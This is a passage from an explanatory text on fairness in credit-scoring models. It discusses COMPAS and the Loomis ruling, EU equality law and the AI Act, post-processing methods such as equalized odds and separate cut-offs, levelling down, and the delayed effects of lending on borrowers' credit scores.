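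The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that considering sex made the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not shown the judge relied on his sex. But it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that reports containing the scores must carry warnings. One warning is that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk. Evidence of unequal error rates thus affected how much weight judges may give the scores. The court did not decide whether unequal error rates violate equal protection, because Loomis had not raised that claim.

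### The European Union

EU equality law distinguishes direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment, from indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. A neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. EU directives have applied these rules to services such as lending since 2000 for race and since 2004 for sex.

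The older directives prohibit age discrimination only in employment. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 prohibits discrimination in the conditions for getting credit. It covers every ground in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age, but allows different conditions when objective criteria justify them. Member states were due to apply it from November 20, 2026. An age gap like the one on Credit could therefore matter more in the EU than in the United States.

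European law has no four-fifths rule. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a rule that protected only workers with two years' service, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The EU's Court of Justice did not think this 8.5-point difference large enough on its face, though it added that a smaller gap could suffice if it persisted for years.

It is much easier to prove that a lender used a protected characteristic than to prove discrimination from a group gap, as a Finnish case shows. In 2018, Finland's discrimination tribunal barred a credit company from scoring people by sex, native language, age and place of residence. The company had refused a man it would have accepted if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. A flip test on one person would show the same thing, and the tribunal did not need evidence of a gap between groups.

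The EU's AI Act places additional duties on those who build or use systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which it classes as high-risk unless they are used to detect fraud. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to reduce them, and document the metrics they use to measure potentially discriminatory effects. Lenders must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Act does not prescribe demographic parity, equalized odds or a maximum gap. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them for credit scoring to December 2, 2027. Equality law applies to lenders in the meantime.

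### Which legal question does each measure help to answer?

| Measure | Legal question | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap or four-fifths ratio | Does a policy fall more heavily on one group? | Data on applicants, the policy responsible, and whether the lender can justify it |
| Equalized odds or equal opportunity gap | None directly, though it may show that people who would repay fare worse in one group | Outcomes for refused applicants, and a reason other than different spreads of risk |
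| Calibration | Does the score predict risk well enough to justify its use? | Whether a less harmful alternative would work as well |
| Flip rate | Does the model use a protected characteristic directly? | Evidence about proxies and why the lender chose them |
| Gaps of two equally accurate models | Is there a less discriminatory alternative? | Proof that the difference is not noise, and that the lender could lawfully use the alternative |

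## What happens when the gap is forced to zero?

A lender can close a demographic parity gap by giving each group its own cut-off score, and an equalized odds gap by also making some decisions at random. Some people then gain loans, others lose them, and the lender usually earns less. Because decisions now depend on group membership, the correction can treat people differently by group where the original classifier did not. Equal approval rates can also lower the later credit scores of the group that gains loans.

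### Where to intervene

Developers can change the training data, for example by copying or reweighting records until the groups are balanced. They can also change the training objective, as the EOSP penalty does, or leave the model alone and adjust its final decisions. Changing the data or the objective requires access to the training process. Narla (2026) points out in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that a company that buys its model from a vendor may not have this access. Adjusting final decisions requires only the scores, the group labels and, for equalized odds, some recorded outcomes.

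### Who gains and who loses?

The lender in the earlier example knows every applicant's chance of repaying and approves those above 0.5. Group 1 has 60 applicants with a 0.8 chance and 40 with a 0.4 chance. Group 2 has 30 applicants with a 0.8 chance and 70 with a 0.4 chance, so the lender approves 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 2.

To equalize the selection rates, the lender can approve more people in group 2, refuse more in group 1, or do both. The table shows the expected results. A repaid loan earns one unit of profit.

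| | Approved in 1 and 2 | Repay | Default | Profit if a default costs 1 | Profit if a default costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off for everyone | 60, 30 | 72 | 18 | 54 | 18 |
| Approve 30 more in group 2 | 60, 60 | 84 | 36 | 48 | −24 |
| Refuse 30 more in group 1 | 30, 30 | 48 | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| Move both groups to 45 | 45, 45 | 66 | 24 | 42 | −6 |

If the lender approves 30 more people in group 2, then 12 of them repay and 18 default. If it instead refuses 30 more people in group 1, then 24 people who would have repaid are denied loans and nobody in group 2 gains anything, which philosophers call levelling down.

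The demographic parity gap is zero in all three corrected policies, so it cannot show which one the lender chose. The equalized odds gap is misleading here because it falls from 29 points to 17 when the lender approves more applicants from group 2, but falls further, to 9, when the lender refuses more applicants from group 1.

In this example, levelling down becomes the cheapest correction once a default costs more than 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns. Lenders usually lose much more on a default than they earn on a repaid loan, so a rule that requires only equal rates gives them a reason to refuse people in the better-off group.

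### Equalizing both error rates

Equalized odds is harder to reach, because one cut-off per group has to match two error rates at once. Hardt and colleagues solved this with random decisions. Their method works as follows:

1. Calculate each group's false positive rate and true positive rate. For this lender, they are 33% and 75% in group 1, and 12.5% and 46% in group 2.
2. Find every pair of rates the lender could reach in each group by sometimes overriding the classifier at random. Refusing everyone gives 0% and 0%, and approving everyone gives 100% and 100%. Reversing every decision gives a fourth point. On a graph of the two rates, random mixtures of these policies fill the four-sided shape between the points.
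3. Find where the two groups' shapes overlap. Any pair of rates in the overlap is possible for both groups.
4. Choose the pair in the overlap that costs the lender least.

If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, the best pair here is a false positive rate of 23.5% and a true positive rate of 52.9%. To reach these rates in group 1, the lender approves a random 71% of the 60 applicants with a 0.8 chance of repaying. In group 2, it approves all 30 such applicants and a random 13% of the other 70.

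About 18 people in group 1 lose a loan and 9 in group 2 gain one. Profit falls from 54 to about 42. An applicant in group 1 with a 0.8 chance of repaying may be denied a loan by chance, while someone in group 2 with a 0.4 chance of repaying gets one. A demographic parity gap of 3.5 points remains because the groups' base rates differ.

Real scores take many values, and each cut-off gives a different pair of error rates. The lender can also mix two cut-offs within a group by approving everyone above the higher one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and deciding at random in between. Equalized odds restricts the lender to pairs on or below both groups' ROC curves, so it cannot use its more accurate predictions for one group unless it can match them in the other. Equal opportunity is easier to reach, because the lender normally needs only one fixed cut-off per group and no random decisions.

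*Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, random adjustment can always turn a useful classifier into one that satisfies equalized odds and is still of some use. But Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, showed that correcting a classifier after training can be "highly suboptimal". Hardt and colleagues had proved that if the original score is nearly optimal, the corrected classifier is too. The two results are compatible because a poor score can stay poor after correction.

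### The cost on real credit scores

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost with 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, divided into four racial groups. They assumed that lending is profitable when at least 82% of borrowers avoid default, which makes a default about 4.6 times as costly as refusing someone who would have repaid. The most profitable policy sets a separate cut-off for each group. The other policies kept the following shares of its profit:

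| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

When the lender used one credit score cut-off for everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white people who would not. Demographic parity reversed the difference. Equalized odds made loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would not default, because the scores were less accurate for some groups and the lender had to make its decisions about the other groups equally inaccurate.

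These percentages depend on how the researchers defined default. They counted an unpaid debt on any account, which was far more common than default on a new loan. The ranking of the criteria by profit can also change. In the small example with equal costs, demographic parity keeps 48 of the 54 units of profit, while equal opportunity keeps 46.5.

### Closing a gap by treating people differently

Separate cut-offs use group membership openly. In the lending example, some applicants in group 2 with a 0.4 chance get loans, while nobody in group 1 with the same chance can. The correction therefore raises the flip rate above the original policy's zero. Under the lending rules described earlier, a US lender could not set separate cut-offs by race or sex.

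Many researchers have therefore tried to close the gap by using the sensitive attribute only in training, to penalise unequal selection rates, and withholding it when the model makes decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that this only hides the different treatment, because the model can raise one group's selection rate only by rewarding features that are more common in that group. If the other features fully reveal group membership, a flexible enough model can exactly reproduce separate cut-offs for each group. If they reveal it only in part, the benefit goes to people who resemble the group, whether or not they belong to it.

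The paper's main example is an invented employer that hired people based only on work experience. Men had about 11 years on average and women about 5. Women also had longer hair. Training a classifier with a fairness penalty produced nearly equal hiring rates for men and women by rewarding long hair. Some short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have got under the old rule, while some long-haired men with less experience were hired.

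The same thing happened with about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme. Lipton and colleagues simulated past discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected, then trained a model with the penalty. It newly rejected 43 students, including five women whose other features were more typical of men. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how such a model could favour applicants in human-computer interaction, which more women have chosen, over those in machine learning. A rule intended to help women would then disadvantage women who want to enter the male-dominated field.

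Lipton and colleagues also proved that, for given selection rates in each group, no rule is more accurate than separate cut-offs. Within each group, separate cut-offs select the people with the best chances first, so they avoid the hair-length problem. On the original table behind Credit, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the penalty lowered accuracy from 82% to 74% and roughly doubled the demographic parity gap it was meant to reduce, from 2 points to 4 in predicted defaults. Separate cut-offs equalized the rates at the same 74% accuracy. Lipton and colleagues point out that this training method relies on an approximation, so the result is weak evidence about penalties in general.

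### When is a correction owed?

The best reply to this objection is that applying the same rule to biased records does not treat people equally. Suppose a lender's scores underestimate the chance of repayment by 0.2 for everyone in group 2. A single cut-off of 0.5 then requires a true chance of 0.7 from group 2 but only 0.5 from group 1. Lowering group 2's cut-off to 0.3 uses group membership, but it requires the same true chance of 0.5 from everyone.

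The same COMPAS score meant a lower risk of reoffending for women than for men, so a court that ignored sex would be stricter with women than with men of equal risk.

This argument justifies a correction as large as the error in the scores. A lender who aimed for a zero gap could easily correct by more or less than that. In the example, a cut-off of 0.3 would produce equal selection rates only if the same share of each group had a true chance above 0.5.

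Hardt and colleagues give another reason for correction, which applies even when the records are accurate. When a lender predicts poorly for a group, the burden falls on people in that group who would repay. Equalizing error rates shifts some of that burden to the lender. Lipton and colleagues accept that treating groups differently may sometimes make up for past discrimination or missing information, but warn that it can be discrimination in other settings. They think deciding whether to do it requires knowledge of the social and historical context.

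### Does the gap stay closed?

A correction that works on one set of people may fail on the next. Narla tested Fairlearn's version of the method on eight prediction tasks, including criminal justice, law school, lending and health care. The correction narrowed the demographic parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases that began above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 that began below 5 points. Some of the results depended heavily on how Narla measured them:

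| Task and model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 35.1 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 | 71.4 |
| The same, leaving out groups of fewer than 30 people | 38.5 | 18.7 |
| School grades, random forest | 23.5 | 36.3 |
| The same, with cut-offs chosen on separate data | 23.5 | 0.7 |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 | 3.1 |

The reported gap was the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. The COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so one person could determine the gap. The random forest had also almost memorised its training data, so cut-offs chosen on that data did not work well for new people. After similar checks, all the cases with large gaps improved.

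The finding about small gaps is weaker because it rests on four cases, two of which come from a comparison of business types rather than groups of people. A gap of 0.9 points can also rise much further than it can fall. Still, there is little reason to risk a correction when the gap is already close to zero.

Narla's results for Lending Club, an online lender, show that a correction can nearly equalise prediction rates and still produce a bad policy. Before the correction, gradient boosting predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction brought this ratio to 0.97 by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from less than 4%, although only 20% had defaulted. Some of this increase came from a change in the quantity the software maximised, but Narla did not test the new objective without the fairness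 constraint, so the two effects cannot be separated.

The usual test set for the German dataset is too small to confirm that a correction has removed the gap, because sampling error alone could produce a wide gap on new borrowers.

### What happens to borrowers afterwards?

Approval is not always good for the borrower, since a default damages a person's credit record. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modeled this effect. If someone has a chance p of repaying, a loan changes their credit score on average by

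p × (gain from repaying) − (1 − p) × (loss from defaulting)

Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 150. A loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repaying is above two thirds. In the lending example, an applicant with a 0.8 chance gains 30 points on average, and one with a 0.4 chance loses 60. With the same cut-off for everyone, the average score in group 2 rises by 9 points. If the lender approves 30 more people in group 2 to equalize the rates, the average falls by 9 points instead.

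Liu and colleagues proved that equal selection rates can cause this kind of harm, particularly when the disadvantaged group is small. In that case, the bank keeps the common approval rate close to the one that suits the larger group, and so lends to many people in the smaller group who are likely to default. Equal opportunity can cause the same harm, but it can also give the disadvantaged group fewer loans than a bank that only maximized profit would.

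In this model, a bank that seeks only profit does not lower either group's average score, because the researchers assume that any loan worth making for the bank also helps the borrower on average, and that refusal does not change a person's score. The case for correction is stronger if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group, because it then refuses more people who would benefit from a loan.

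They suggest choosing the policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores, within a limit on lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) takes a related approach, training a model to be as accurate as possible while limiting its delayed harm. Both approaches need a reliable estimate of how a loan affects people, which the German and Credit datasets cannot provide. In *When fairness metrics fail*, Fadina and Schmidt (2024) similarly conclude that making groups equally well off in mortgage lending also requires reducing the harm that default causes.

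*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, November 2026) compared two ways to help the worse-off group. It simulated 500,000 loan applicants using US credit scores for Black and white borrowers. The lender aimed either to equalize rejection rates or to lower the worse-off group's rejection rate. Both aims lowered the cut-off for Black applicants. The cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700 under the first aim and hardly moved under the second.

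Some of the newly approved Black borrowers repaid and became safer customers, so a moderately lower cut-off for Black applicants could pay for itself. Under the equalizing policy, the profit lost by refusing more white applicants outweighed this gain, so levelling down hurt the lender as well as the people it refused.

These results depend on invented score changes. In this comparison, refusal lowered an applicant's score by 50 points, so a loan was better for the score than refusal if the chance of repaying was above 44%, rather than above two thirds. Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender's accuracy can improve because its borrowers are worse off. When they assumed that scores could only fall, more approvals led to more defaults among Black applicants, and many of those applicants then had scores so low that the lender could correctly refuse them the next time.

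### Does a correction reveal the cause?

We learn very little about a gap's cause by closing it, because separate cut-offs for each group can close it whatever the cause. Hardt and colleagues describe two cases in which the scores, outcomes and group labels match statistically, both before and after the same adjustment. In one, the original score combines financial activity with extra points for belonging to a group, and the adjustment removes those points. In the other, the original score measures only wealth, and the adjustment introduces group membership by subtracting points from the wealthier group and adding points to the other group.

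The loss of accuracy from a correction is a better clue to why the gap exists. If a gap closes on new data with no loss of accuracy and about the same number of approvals, the model did not need the gap to predict the recorded outcomes. Noise, poor training or associations the model added may have caused it. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed differences probably helped to predict those outcomes, but they may reflect either real differences in risk or bias in the records.

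When a correction fails on new people, the first things to check are small groups and overfitting. To find the cause of a gap that persists, researchers have to change one suspected cause and leave the cut-off rule unchanged. Qian and colleagues did this by rearranging the links in the German graph. The gap fell as a result, which is evidence that the links contributed to it. Adjusting the final decisions could not have provided this evidence.
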